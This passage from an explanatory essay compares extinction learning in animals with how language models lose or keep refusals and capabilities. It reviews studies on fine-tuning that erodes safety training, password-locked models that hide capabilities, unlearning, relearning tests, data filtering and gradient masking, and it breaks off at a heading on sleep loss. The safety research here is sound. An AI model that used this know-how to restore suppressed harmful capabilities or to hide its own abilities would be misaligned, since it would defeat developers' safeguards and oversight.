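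How easily a response returns is also an imperfect measure of how much of it survives. Pavlov noticed that extinction could continue after salivation had reached zero, since further repetitions made recovery slower. He measured the depth of extinction by how long a reflex took to recover, or by how many reinforcements were needed to restore it, which resembles the restoration-cost standard for models. But Bouton describes experiments in which rats relearned a fear more slowly than they had first learned it, apparently because they were still retrieving extinction, even though other tests confirmed that the original learning was intact. Slow relearning is therefore weak evidence of removal in animals, as it is in models.

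The four forms of return may not share one mechanism. *Sex-dependent effects of chronic exercise on cognitive flexibility but not hippocampal Bdnf*, a study of aging mice, cites evidence that damage to the hippocampus can abolish renewal but not reinstatement, and that damage to the fornix, a bundle of fibres connected to the hippocampus, can abolish reinstatement but not renewal or spontaneous recovery. So even in animals, a treatment that prevents one form of return may not prevent the others.

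### Can restraint weaken the memory itself?

Some research suggests that holding a memory back can damage it. In the think/no-think task, which Anderson and Green introduced in 2001, people learn pairs of words such as "lamp" and "tiger". The experimenter then shows them "lamp" many times and asks them to keep "tiger" out of mind. Afterwards they recall "tiger" less often than words from pairs they neither practised nor suppressed. The loss can appear even with a fresh hint, such as "an animal beginning with t", so more than the link from "lamp" has weakened. However, the effect is hard to reproduce. Bulevich and colleagues failed to find it in a series of experiments published in 2006, and a 2021 meta-analysis by Stramaccia and colleagues found a modest average effect in healthy people.

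Other researchers have tried to rewrite the original memory. *Effects of Postretrieval-Extinction Learning on Return of Contextually Controlled Cued Fear* (Meir Drexler, Merz and colleagues, 2014) explains that recalling a stored memory makes it open to change for several hours, until it stabilises again in a process called reconsolidation. An experimenter can therefore give one reminder of the cue, wait briefly, and carry out extinction before the memory stabilises. Monfils and colleagues reported in 2009 that this prevented fear from returning in rats, and Schiller and colleagues reported the same in people in 2010.

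Attempts to repeat these results have often failed. Luyten and Beckers could not reproduce the rat result in 2017, and Chalkia and colleagues found no lasting benefit in a registered replication with people in 2020. In *Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories*, 40 people learned to fear a virtual-reality setting, and a reminder before extinction did not change how much of the fear returned. *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* reports success with an extra step. Mice with a month-old fear spent five minutes in an unfamiliar arena two hours before the reminder and extinction. They showed no spontaneous recovery, renewal or reinstatement afterwards, though each test group had only about nine mice.

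Researchers once thought that extinction within minutes of the original learning might erase it more fully. Charles and colleagues note that the accepted view is now the reverse, because the effects of such early extinction don't last as well as those of extinction a day later. The human and animal evidence therefore suggests that the first memory usually survives, though inhibiting it may weaken it.

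A person changes a memory by recalling it or pushing it away, but a deployed language model's weights stay the same however often it refuses, so neither kind of erosion carries over directly. If refusing weakens a harmful capability, it can do so only during training.

### The closest counterparts in a model

Safety training resembles counterconditioning, a variant of extinction, even more closely than it resembles extinction itself. In extinction, the outcome that a cue predicted stops coming, while in counterconditioning a different outcome replaces it. The animal then learns a new response to the cue, much as a model learns to answer a harmful request with a refusal. The old response survives counterconditioning too. Bouton describes rats that learned to associate a tone with shock and then with food. Their fear of the tone came back after they received more shocks.

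| How the response returns in animals | Closest counterpart in a language model |
|---|---|
| Spontaneous recovery: time passes | None while the weights stay fixed |
| Renewal: the surroundings change | A harmful request in a form or setting that safety training didn't cover |
| Reinstatement: the outcome occurs without the cue | Training on a different kind of harmful material |
| Rapid reacquisition: cue and outcome occur together again | Retraining on harmful requests paired with harmful answers |

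Spontaneous recovery has no real counterpart in language models. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* explains it as a decay of inhibition over time, but a model's stored weights don't decay. If nobody alters a model for a year, its tendency to refuse stays the same. If a model does become less safe over time, either someone has retrained it or people have found better ways to ask for unsafe output.

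Reinstatement has only a loose parallel in language models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then misbehaved on unrelated requests. Similarly, a few shocks can make rats fear a tone again after that fear has been extinguished. But the rats recover a response they once had, whereas the model may have learned a new general disposition. It is also unclear what would correspond to the shock, since a model in pretraining learns to predict text and receives nothing comparable to food or pain.

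Renewal is a much better match. Bouton's account predicts that restraint learned in one setting will be unreliable in others, and the disguised requests that barely activated Llama's safety changes fit this prediction. So do the password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024), which were trained to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The password works like the original chamber, because the full ability appears only when the prompt contains it.

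These models are useful because researchers know the hidden capability exists. A researcher who fails to elicit a skill from an ordinary model can't tell whether the model lacks it or the attempt was too weak. With a password-locked model, the researcher can check by using the password. Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on a few high-quality demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. Restoring one skill could also restore others, even some locked with different passwords. Reinforcement learning often worked when the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations. Training on poor demonstrations was less reliable.

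Capabilities are probably less certain to survive in safety-trained models than in password-locked ones. Password-locked models kept practising the strong performance during training whenever the password appeared, while ordinary safety training gives a model no such practice at answering harmful requests. Password-locked models show that a capability can be completely absent from normal behaviour and still be easy to restore, but they can't show how much of a capability survives when nothing in the training maintains it.

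### Harmless training that weakens refusal

The closest parallel in models to spontaneous recovery is the loss of safety after training unrelated to harm. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on two general datasets of instructions and answers from which all safety-related questions had been removed. They then tested the models on 440 unsafe requests. The share that the models fulfilled rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset.

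To find out why, they had the Llama model answer the training questions itself, then trained it on its own answers. The procedure was the same and the weights still changed, but the model lost much less of its safety. With one set of questions, it became slightly safer at first. New content or an unfamiliar style of answer therefore seems to cause more of the damage than retraining itself.

The size of the effect is hard to measure exactly. At one stage, the Llama model's scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across training runs that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Some answers that counted as fulfilling a request were also essentially harmless. But the direction of the change was consistent, and the models are unlikely to have learned to do harm from harmless instructions.

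This is a more awkward problem for a developer than rapid reacquisition, because a company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions may weaken its refusals without noticing, while someone who retrains a model on harmful examples presumably wants it to be unsafe.

### Elasticity and the weight of pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that models, like springs, tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. They call this tendency elasticity and derive it from data compression theory.

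1. A model that predicts text can also compress it. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/8 costs 3. Training a model to predict better is the same as training it to use fewer bits.
2. A model of limited size can't capture every detail of its data. Ji and colleagues picture the possible texts as a branching tree and assume that the model learns the tree only to a certain depth, which is greater for larger models.
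3. They treat the pretraining data D₁, the smaller set of alignment data D₂ and a still smaller set of later data D₃ as one pool that the model compresses together. Each set counts in proportion to its size.
4. As D₃ grows, the model compresses both earlier sets less well. The rate of deterioration is inversely proportional to the size of the set, so if D₁ is 1,000 times as large as D₂, the alignment data suffers roughly 1,000 times as fast.

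The last step assumes that probability in each dataset follows a Pareto distribution, in which a few items are very common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues name this as the main theoretical limitation. Pooling the data is at least as serious a limitation because it ignores the order of training. When networks learn one thing after another, they often lose the earlier material first, which is the opposite of what elasticity predicts.

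Ji and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, they saved copies of a model at three stages of fine-tuning and trained each copy on answers from another. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave a lower error than the reverse, though sometimes only slightly. But the two directions use different texts, and the earlier copy's answers may be easier to predict.

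In the second experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe examples started out safer but lost their safety faster, and ended up less safe. The drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. Extinction in animals doesn't follow this pattern, since extra extinction trials leave renewal unchanged and can slow reacquisition. They also scored how safe the answers were, so the result shows a disposition returning but is little evidence about the quality of the harmful capability.

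### Refusals as outliers

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that how long refusals last depends greatly on their wording, not only on the amount of data. Half of one Llama model's replies to harmful requests began "I cannot provide information", whereas the most common opening for replies to ordinary requests appeared in about 1% of them. The researchers call such stock refusals outliers, meaning narrow patterns with little connection to the rest of what the model has learned. In their tests, a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 steps.

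They then trained three models on either fixed refusals or natural answers that explained what was wrong with each request. Afterwards they trained all of them on 10,000 harmless instructions. The table gives the percentage of harmful replies to harmful requests.

| Model | Fixed refusals, before and after harmless training | Natural answers, before and after harmless training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 → 74.8 | 28.8 → 58.7 |
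| Mistral-7B | 23.9 → 86.5 | 10.5 → 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 → 79.8 | 35.1 → 60.6 |

Every model ended up safer with natural answers, partly because it started safer. The rise was clearly smaller with natural answers only in Llama, at about 26 points compared with 38 for stock answers. In Qwen it was slightly larger. Stock wording may therefore explain some of the fragility, but most of the loss occurred with either kind of answer.

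Preference training didn't prevent the loss either. One Mistral model gave harmful replies to 0.06% of requests after DPO and to 75.4% after the training on harmless examples. This large a change is strong evidence that the model could already produce harmful replies, but weaker evidence that it had dangerous skills. When Zhang and colleagues graded a Llama model without safety training, an automatic classifier flagged 92.5% of its replies as unsafe, but only 27.5% contained specific, usable detail.

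### When later training masks safety

Later training can also hide safe behaviour, much as safety training hides harmful behaviour. Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, studied models that had learned to reason at length from the outputs of DeepSeek R1. These models solve mathematical problems well but answer harmful requests more often than ordinary chat models.

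Li and colleagues first tried adding safety reminders or examples of safe replies to the prompt. The best of three methods reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's harmful replies from 33% to 17% on one set of requests and from 29% to 1% on another. The model's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 88% to 77%. The reminders resemble the cue that helped Brooks's animals retrieve extinction, although a model might respond to them simply because it follows instructions.

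The researchers then removed neurons that were important for reasoning but not for safety. This clearly reduced harmful replies, while removing a random 20% of neurons made no difference. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training had masked the safety mechanisms without removing them. But harmful replies may also have fallen because the models had become generally less competent. Their repair method partly avoids this problem, because they report that it restored safety in four reasoning models without reducing their reasoning performance. The method trains a small set of added weights to bring the model's activations on harmful requests closer to those of the version without the reasoning neurons.

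It is less certain what exactly came back. Li and colleagues mention that the R1-derived models did not start from safety-trained ones, so the recovered behaviour may come from pretraining. Qi and colleagues found that pretraining already teaches a model how to continue a refusal. Either way, the model could still behave safely but was not doing so, just as a model can retain a harmful capability without using it after safety training. A developer who finds that a model has stopped refusing therefore can't assume that it has lost the ability to refuse.

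## Attempts to remove a capability, and how they are checked

If harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, a developer may prefer to remove the harmful capability itself. Researchers have tried to delete capabilities from trained models and to train models that never acquire them. Most attempts at deletion have turned out to suppress the capability instead of removing it. The methods that come closest to removal all involve training a network from scratch or nearly from scratch.

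### How unlearning works

Most unlearning methods start with two collections of text, a forget set that contains the unwanted knowledge and a retain set that shows what the model should keep. The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the model's loss on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers it. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct token.

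The loss has no maximum, so this training has no natural stopping point. It can quickly ruin the whole model, as Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) explain in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning. Researchers therefore usually add the ordinary loss on the retain set and train the model to minimise

L = −L_forget + L_retain.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead pushes the model's activations at certain layers towards a random direction when the model reads text from the forget set. On other text, it keeps the activations close to those of the original model. Other methods train the model on wrong answers, or make its predictions on the forget set as uninformative as possible.

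Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent as an attempt to remove knowledge and RMU as an attempt only to suppress it. The distinction has made little difference in practice, because retraining brings back most of the knowledge after either method.

### How much comes back

Deeb and Roger tested gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU and training on wrong answers in 2024, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The facts included the dates of twentieth-century events and a filtered set of hazardous knowledge. After unlearning, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 independent ones. They measured recovery as

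accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

For facts learned in pretraining, recovery was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had done little damage to other knowledge. This figure slightly overstates the recovery because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 80% on questions with four options, 88% recovery would mean a score of about 70%, but a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing. Measured from that 25% baseline, the model would have recovered about 83% of the knowledge.

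Their results also suggest that researchers may overestimate how well unlearning works if they test it on facts they have just taught the model by fine-tuning, because knowledge from pretraining seems harder to unlearn.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a developer receives many successive requests to make a model forget material. They applied gradient ascent 100 times to Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, and then briefly retrained it on all the material it was supposed to have forgotten. The table gives its accuracy at two learning rates.

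| Learning rate | Forget set: original → unlearned → retrained | Retain set: original → unlearned → retrained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 | 78.9% → 9.1% → 80.0% | 65.5% → 6.2% → 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 78.9% → 0.0% → 2.1% | 65.5% → 0.0% → 1.8% |

Unlearning ruined only the model trained at the higher rate, although both models looked ruined afterward. That model's activations had moved more than ten times as far from their original positions as the other model's, so the researchers could have predicted the difference before any retraining.

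The retraining used the forget set, so some of the recovery on that set may be new learning. The recovery on the retain set is better evidence because the retraining data didn't contain that material, so the model must have kept most of what it needed to handle it.

Neither learning rate produced a model that had permanently lost only the target, which is what a developer would want. In the main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set restored performance. Xu and colleagues found one apparent exception, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to 37.8% and rose only to 46.9% after retraining. But this retraining used none of the forgotten text, so an attacker with a few samples of it might have recovered much more. Accuracy on the retain set had also fallen by almost 10 points.

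### Looking for the missing knowledge inside

Retraining can show that knowledge survived, but not where in the model it is. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for surviving knowledge in the middle layers of an image classifier. The classifier had learned general visual features from a large collection of pictures, then how to sort images into ten classes. They used 12 methods to make it forget one class, birds in one dataset and petrol pumps in another.

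To find features typical of the forgotten class, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-describes activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. They then changed the value of each such feature in the unlearned model to

h_unl + α(h_orig − h_unl),

where h_unl is its value in the unlearned model and h_orig its value in the original model for the same image. Setting α to 1 would copy the original value. Jang and colleagues set it to 10, which exaggerates the difference tenfold.

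When they did this at the deepest layer they tested, the classifier recognised more than 80% of the forgotten class's images with eight of the 12 methods, on both datasets. In most of these cases, it had previously recognised none of them. They conclude that most methods only suppress the class.

The test is lenient, though, because it takes the missing information from the original model and amplifies it. A success shows that the later layers still respond to bird features, but not that the earlier layers still produce them. One of the 12 methods was to retrain the pretrained network on the other nine classes, and that network reached about 99%. Jang and colleagues attribute this to bird features left over from pretraining, but the injected signal might have been enough by itself. A network that had not been trained on birds at any stage would have been a useful control.

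The capability recovered after every method except one, which resets some of the model's layers. That result is also ambiguous, because the reset layers might be unable to use the old features even if earlier layers still compute them.

### Features that share a dimension

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, built a network small enough for researchers to trace every signal. They designed it to compress 16 features into four numbers and then reconstruct all 16. Because there are only four dimensions, the features have to share them. In the case they examine most closely, features A and B lie in opposite directions along one axis, so deleting the axis to remove B would also remove A.

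Suppose the axis holds the value of B minus the value of A. An input with B at 0.6 then gives 0.6, and an input with A at 0.6 gives −0.6. The output for B reports this number if it is positive and zero if it isn't. Training can silence B by subtracting a constant, say 1:

| Input | Score before | Score after subtracting 1 | Output | Output if the minus sign is ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
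| A at 0.6 | −0.6 | −1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The network now gives no output for either input, but their scores are as far apart as before. Adding the 1 back restores B's output. Ignoring the minus sign also raises the output, but raises it more for A, which is the wrong feature.

Across 100 networks, Samanta and colleagues measured how often an input containing B scored higher than one without it, where 50% is chance. The rate was 50.5% after suppression, rose to 81.5% when the constant was restored, and fell to 15.9% when the sign was ignored. More output from a silenced model is therefore not enough to show that a capability has returned. Restoring the constant also brought back only part of the capability. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the restored output detected only 35.5% of inputs containing B.

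In this experiment, the suppression was on the output side because the researchers had frozen the encoder, the half of the network that compresses the input. When they let the encoder train at the same rate as the rest, the strength of B's signal in the four numbers fell from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the constant no longer helped.

Surprisingly, most of this weakening came from training on the other features. In a follow-up, training only the other 15 outputs reduced B's signal to 0.0025, while training only B's output left it at 0.176. B is unrelated to the other features, so any trace of it in the shared dimensions adds error to their reconstruction. If v is B's contribution to the four numbers, the loss on the other outputs is

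L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv,

where σ² is how much B varies, n is the number of outputs, and H describes how strongly the other outputs pick up a signal in each direction. The added error grows with the square of B's strength, so training shrinks B wherever the other outputs can pick it up. The formula assumes that the rest of the network stays fixed, which it doesn't in real training.

Even after all this, a more flexible probe could still detect B well above chance, at about 72%.

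Safety fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's early layers as well as its late ones, so a language model may be more like the network with the trainable encoder. Further training on ordinary tasks could then erode a suppressed capability, but only if the capability interferes with those tasks. The skills needed to write malware probably help with ordinary programming, so the same training would probably maintain them. Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models follow the pattern of their small network.

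### Copying the behaviour into a new network

Perfect behaviour would not prove that unlearning had worked either. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model appeared to have forgotten Korean.

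When the researchers retrained both models on Korean, the one that had learned the language before improved much faster. They also trained a third model from random weights to copy the same oracle. It gave nearly the same answers as the other two but learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The same thing happened when they repeated the experiment with multiplication and division.

The difference must lie in the weights, which suggests distillation as a remedy. Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs, and developers already use it to make cheaper versions of large models. Lee and colleagues first applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then distilled that model into a network with random weights. The new network learned the useful behaviour without receiving the weights that had stored the unwanted knowledge. In some tests it relearned that knowledge almost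 as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. It did less well when unlearning had damaged the model it was copying.

Training a new network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model partway and then repairing it by distillation. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to destroy and β sets how much noise to add. If θ is 0.8, α is 0.6, β is 0.1 and N happens to be 0.5, the new weight is 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. A higher α makes the lost knowledge harder to relearn and the repair more costly. At its strongest setting, this method was as resistant as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

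The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion parameters. The method made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by almost 5%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as was used to pretrain it.

### Leaving the knowledge out of pretraining

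A developer who filters the pretraining data doesn't have to delete anything afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed text related to biological threats. (They tested knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself, as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.)

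Both of their filters use a list of keywords taken from 24,453 specialist documents. Any document with at least two of these terms counts as suspect, which was about 8% of the main pretraining data. The stronger filter discards every suspect document. The weaker one also does this for the main data, but in the final stage of training it passes suspect documents to a small classifier meant to keep ordinary science. It discards about 5% of that stage's documents, compared with 9% for the stronger filter. Filtering with the classifier used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

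A model can beat chance on the standard multiple-choice test without knowing the answers, since always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

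The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text might have effects that these benchmarks miss.

They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations when it reads harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models learned nothing about biological threats from the same text.

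A filtered model passes the restoration-cost standard almost automatically, since it is close to a model that never learned the capability. It is more useful to know how much computing and data it takes to teach the model what was filtered out. The training took little computing, about 17 hours on two processors. Good training material may be the bigger obstacle, as the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests the researchers used cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker with the computing and the material could presumably continue training well beyond 10,000 steps.

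A filtered model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and put the abstract containing the answer in each prompt. The filtered models did well. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself, though so could a person with the same search engine.

Circuit breaking prevented models from using the passages, so it complements filtering. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also supplied the passage, every combination of defences failed. Filtering evidently keeps a model from knowing a fact but does not stop it from using that fact when given it.

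Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs precise knowledge to help with a weapon but not to be abusive.

### Confining the knowledge to a removable part

Filters make mistakes, and harmful passages turn up in otherwise harmless documents. Selective gradient masking is a pretraining method for limiting the effect of text that a filter misses. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme.

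1. The developer reserves a small part of each layer for the unwanted subject.
2. When the model trains on text labelled as unwanted, the procedure updates only the reserved weights.
3. When it trains on text labelled as safe, the procedure switches the reserved part off, so the model learns to manage without it.
4. Unlabelled text trains the whole network in the normal way.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

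The advantage is that once the reserved part has begun to specialise, unlabelled unwanted material mostly changes that part too. In a test with English and Spanish stories, a model was trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model's remaining ability in Spanish was about what an ordinary model would gain from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, although the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

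Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and tried to keep them from learning biology. They compared their method with RMU and with two filters, and counted the retraining steps each model needed to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model. If we treat the strictly filtered model as one that never learned biology, we can use these counts to calculate R, the restoration-cost ratio.

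| Method | Retraining steps | R |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 0.14 |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 325 | 0.93 |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 1 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 1 |

These values are approximate because some biology probably remains even in the strictly filtered articles. The masked model was also slightly worse on general subjects, which may explain part of its resistance. Late in the retraining, its progress matched that of a model with the weaker filter that had been trained for less time and started out equally weak on those subjects. Even so, the gap between RMU and the other methods is large. The masked model knew more about medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered one, which never saw articles on those subjects. But masking increased the computing needed by about 5–6%.

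Shilov and colleagues measured how well the models predict text, which is only a proxy for what the models can do. They expect a masked model to still be able to use dangerous information in its prompt.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method that gives each sensitive subject its own module. A developer can switch each module on or off depending on what a user needs and how far the developer trusts that user. One model from a single training run can then replace several separately filtered models. Anthropic worked on the method but calls the results preliminary. It has not applied the method to any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

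### Preventing, reducing and restricting

Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish controls on the training data, on the learning process and on the deployed system. Data filtering prevents a capability from forming. Distillation prevents it from forming in the new network, but the original model keeps it. Selective gradient masking lets the knowledge form in one part of the network and then deletes that part. Ordinary unlearning makes a model less likely to display a capability but usually leaves the capability easy to restore. Refusal training and filters on inputs and outputs restrict access to a capability that the model still has.

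Anthropic applied several of these approaches to cybersecurity in 2026. In April, it reported that it had tried to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities during training. Lower scores on cyber tests would be consistent with a reduction, but they couldn't show how much of the capabilities had been removed. To measure that, Anthropic would need to run a relearning test and compare the result with that of a model that had never learned them.

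In July, the company said it had left cyber training out of Claude Opus 5. This avoids whatever capability that training would have added, which could be substantial. But it is a narrower measure than filtering pretraining data, because a model that can program well and was trained on text about software flaws already has much of what an attacker needs.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, are a clear case of restricted access. Anthropic's announcement describes them as the same underlying model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. Mythos users have access to the capability behind Fable's safeguards, so nobody needs a relearning test to find out whether it survives.

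### When suppression may be enough

Relearning tests, restored constants and injected features all require access to a model's weights or activations, which someone who can only send prompts to a company's server doesn't have. That person's success depends on how often a prompt gets past the safeguards, regardless of whether a capability would take 50 training steps to restore or 5,000. Ren and colleagues make the related point that a law on deleting personal data may require real removal, whereas blocking harmful knowledge may require only that the model doesn't output it.

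Suppression also has an advantage over removal when knowledge has good uses. A hospital laboratory and a would-be poisoner may ask about the same toxin, and a developer that has only restricted the knowledge can still give it to the laboratory. Filtering doesn't entirely rule out such selective access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep sensitive information in a database and connect a filtered model to it only for trusted users, which would make the weakness they found in filtered models useful. But a database can supply facts more easily than a skill such as finding flaws in software.

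The argument depends on the developer keeping control of the model. If someone steals or leaks the weights, the developer can't take the copy back, and how hard it is to restore a suppressed capability matters a great deal. A developer that lets customers fine-tune its model also gives up some control, since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

Removing a capability would also make it easier to argue that a model is safe. Siddiqui and colleagues want developers to combine several kinds of control because each one fails in its own way. O'Brien and colleagues expect input filters to reduce successful attacks but not stop them all. A developer who could show that a model lacked a capability would not have to show that every safeguard always works.

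If a model's weights stay private, suppressing a capability can still be better than removing it, particularly when the capability can't be separated from useful ones. But the developer then has to know how reliably the suppression works in ordinary use, including in long and difficult conversations.

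## Fatigue: long use and a degraded system

People often blame fatigue when they lose their temper or give in to temptation, but the word covers several conditions, each with different evidence. A person may have used up a limited supply of self-control on an earlier task, worked on one task for too long, or missed a night's sleep. Using a language model doesn't change its weights, so none of these conditions has an exact counterpart in a model. The closest candidates are very long conversations and small errors in the model's weights or activations.

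### Ego depletion

Ego depletion is the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use. Baumeister and colleagues introduced the term in 1998. In the usual experiment, two groups each do two tasks in a row. The first task requires self-control from only one group, and the second requires it from both. If the group that needed self-control for both tasks does worse on the second than the other group, it has presumably used up some of the resource.

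A 2010 meta-analysis of 198 studies put the average effect at d = 0.62, where d is the difference between the groups' means divided by the standard deviation. At that size, the average depleted person would do worse than about 73% of the control group. But small studies are more likely to be published if their results are positive, which inflates the average of published results. Carter and colleagues corrected for this in 2015 and found an effect close to zero. Hagger and Chatzisarantis, who conducted the original meta-analysis, acknowledge this finding in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (2016). In *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* (2019), Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski report that another meta-analysis, which counted only tasks directly connected to self-control, found an effect of 0.38, or 0.24 after correction.

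Hagger and Chatzisarantis organised a replication of the depletion effect in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. For seven and a half minutes, people in the control group pressed a button whenever a word contained the letter "e". People in the depletion group did the same but had to hold back if the "e" was next to another vowel or one letter away from one. Everyone then did a task that required them to ignore distracting numbers. The average effect size was 0.04. Only three laboratories found an effect clearly different from zero, and one of those effects was in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Researchers at all but one of the laboratories had predicted a substantial effect, so the organisers had not simply recruited sceptics.

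Defenders of ego depletion blamed the choice of task. Baumeister and Vohs argued that participants had nothing to override because they hadn't first formed a habit of responding to every "e". Hagger and Chatzisarantis replied that participants still had to resist an urge to respond under time pressure, and that earlier experiments had also skipped the habit-forming stage.

Dang (2016) reanalysed the data in *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* and found that the depletion group reported hardly any more fatigue than the control group. Within the depletion group, people who reported more effort were slower and less consistent on the second task, a pattern that didn't appear in the control group. This is suggestive, but Dang tried four ratings and only effort gave this result. The experimenters also didn't control who found the first task effortful. People who struggled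 with it may have been likely to struggle with the second task anyway, and the control task may have been too easy to reveal such people.

Vohs and colleagues tried again with 36 laboratories and more than 3,500 people. In 20 laboratories, participants first got into the habit of crossing out every "e", and the researchers later measured how long they persisted with tracing puzzles, some of them impossible. In the other 16, participants wrote a text while avoiding certain letters, then guessed the answers to questions such as how many seeds a watermelon has. The overall result was inconclusive, although some analyses showed a small effect on persistence.

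Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, object that guessing about watermelons doesn't require self-control, and that giving up on an impossible puzzle may be sensible. Both objections are fair, but Englert and Bertrams also concede that psychologists do not agree on which tasks are valid or how long a depleting task should last. Until they do, defenders of ego depletion can explain away almost any negative result by saying the task was wrong, which makes the theory hard to test. The same problem would affect a claim that language models get tired, unless researchers said beforehand what would tire them.

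### Time on task

A few minutes may be too short to tire anyone. Radel and colleagues point out that most depletion experiments used tasks of less than 10 minutes, whereas performance on inhibition tasks rarely declines within the first 40 minutes. They therefore had students do a Stroop task for an hour. The word and the colour conflicted on 75% of trials for one group and on none for the other.

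Before and after this hour, the students pressed a left or right key according to the colour of a circle, which could appear on either side of the screen. People respond more slowly when the circle appears on the opposite side from the correct key, and this delay measures how hard it is to hold back the automatic response. In the first experiment, with 82 students, the delay rose from 17.2 to 25.3 milliseconds (ms) in the group that had practised with conflict. In the control group it went from 23.6 to 20.1 ms, which is not a reliable change.

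Tired inhibition could explain that result, but so could chance, because the two groups had started about 6 ms apart and chance differences of this kind tend to shrink or reverse when people repeat a test. Accuracy in the first group also fell, from 94.0% to 91.9%, but not reliably more on trials with conflict than on trials without it. A general loss of concentration would explain that at least as well as a loss of inhibition. A second experiment tested 52 people in both conditions and found no effect, although the researchers had designed the procedure to make one as likely as possible.

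### Sleep loss

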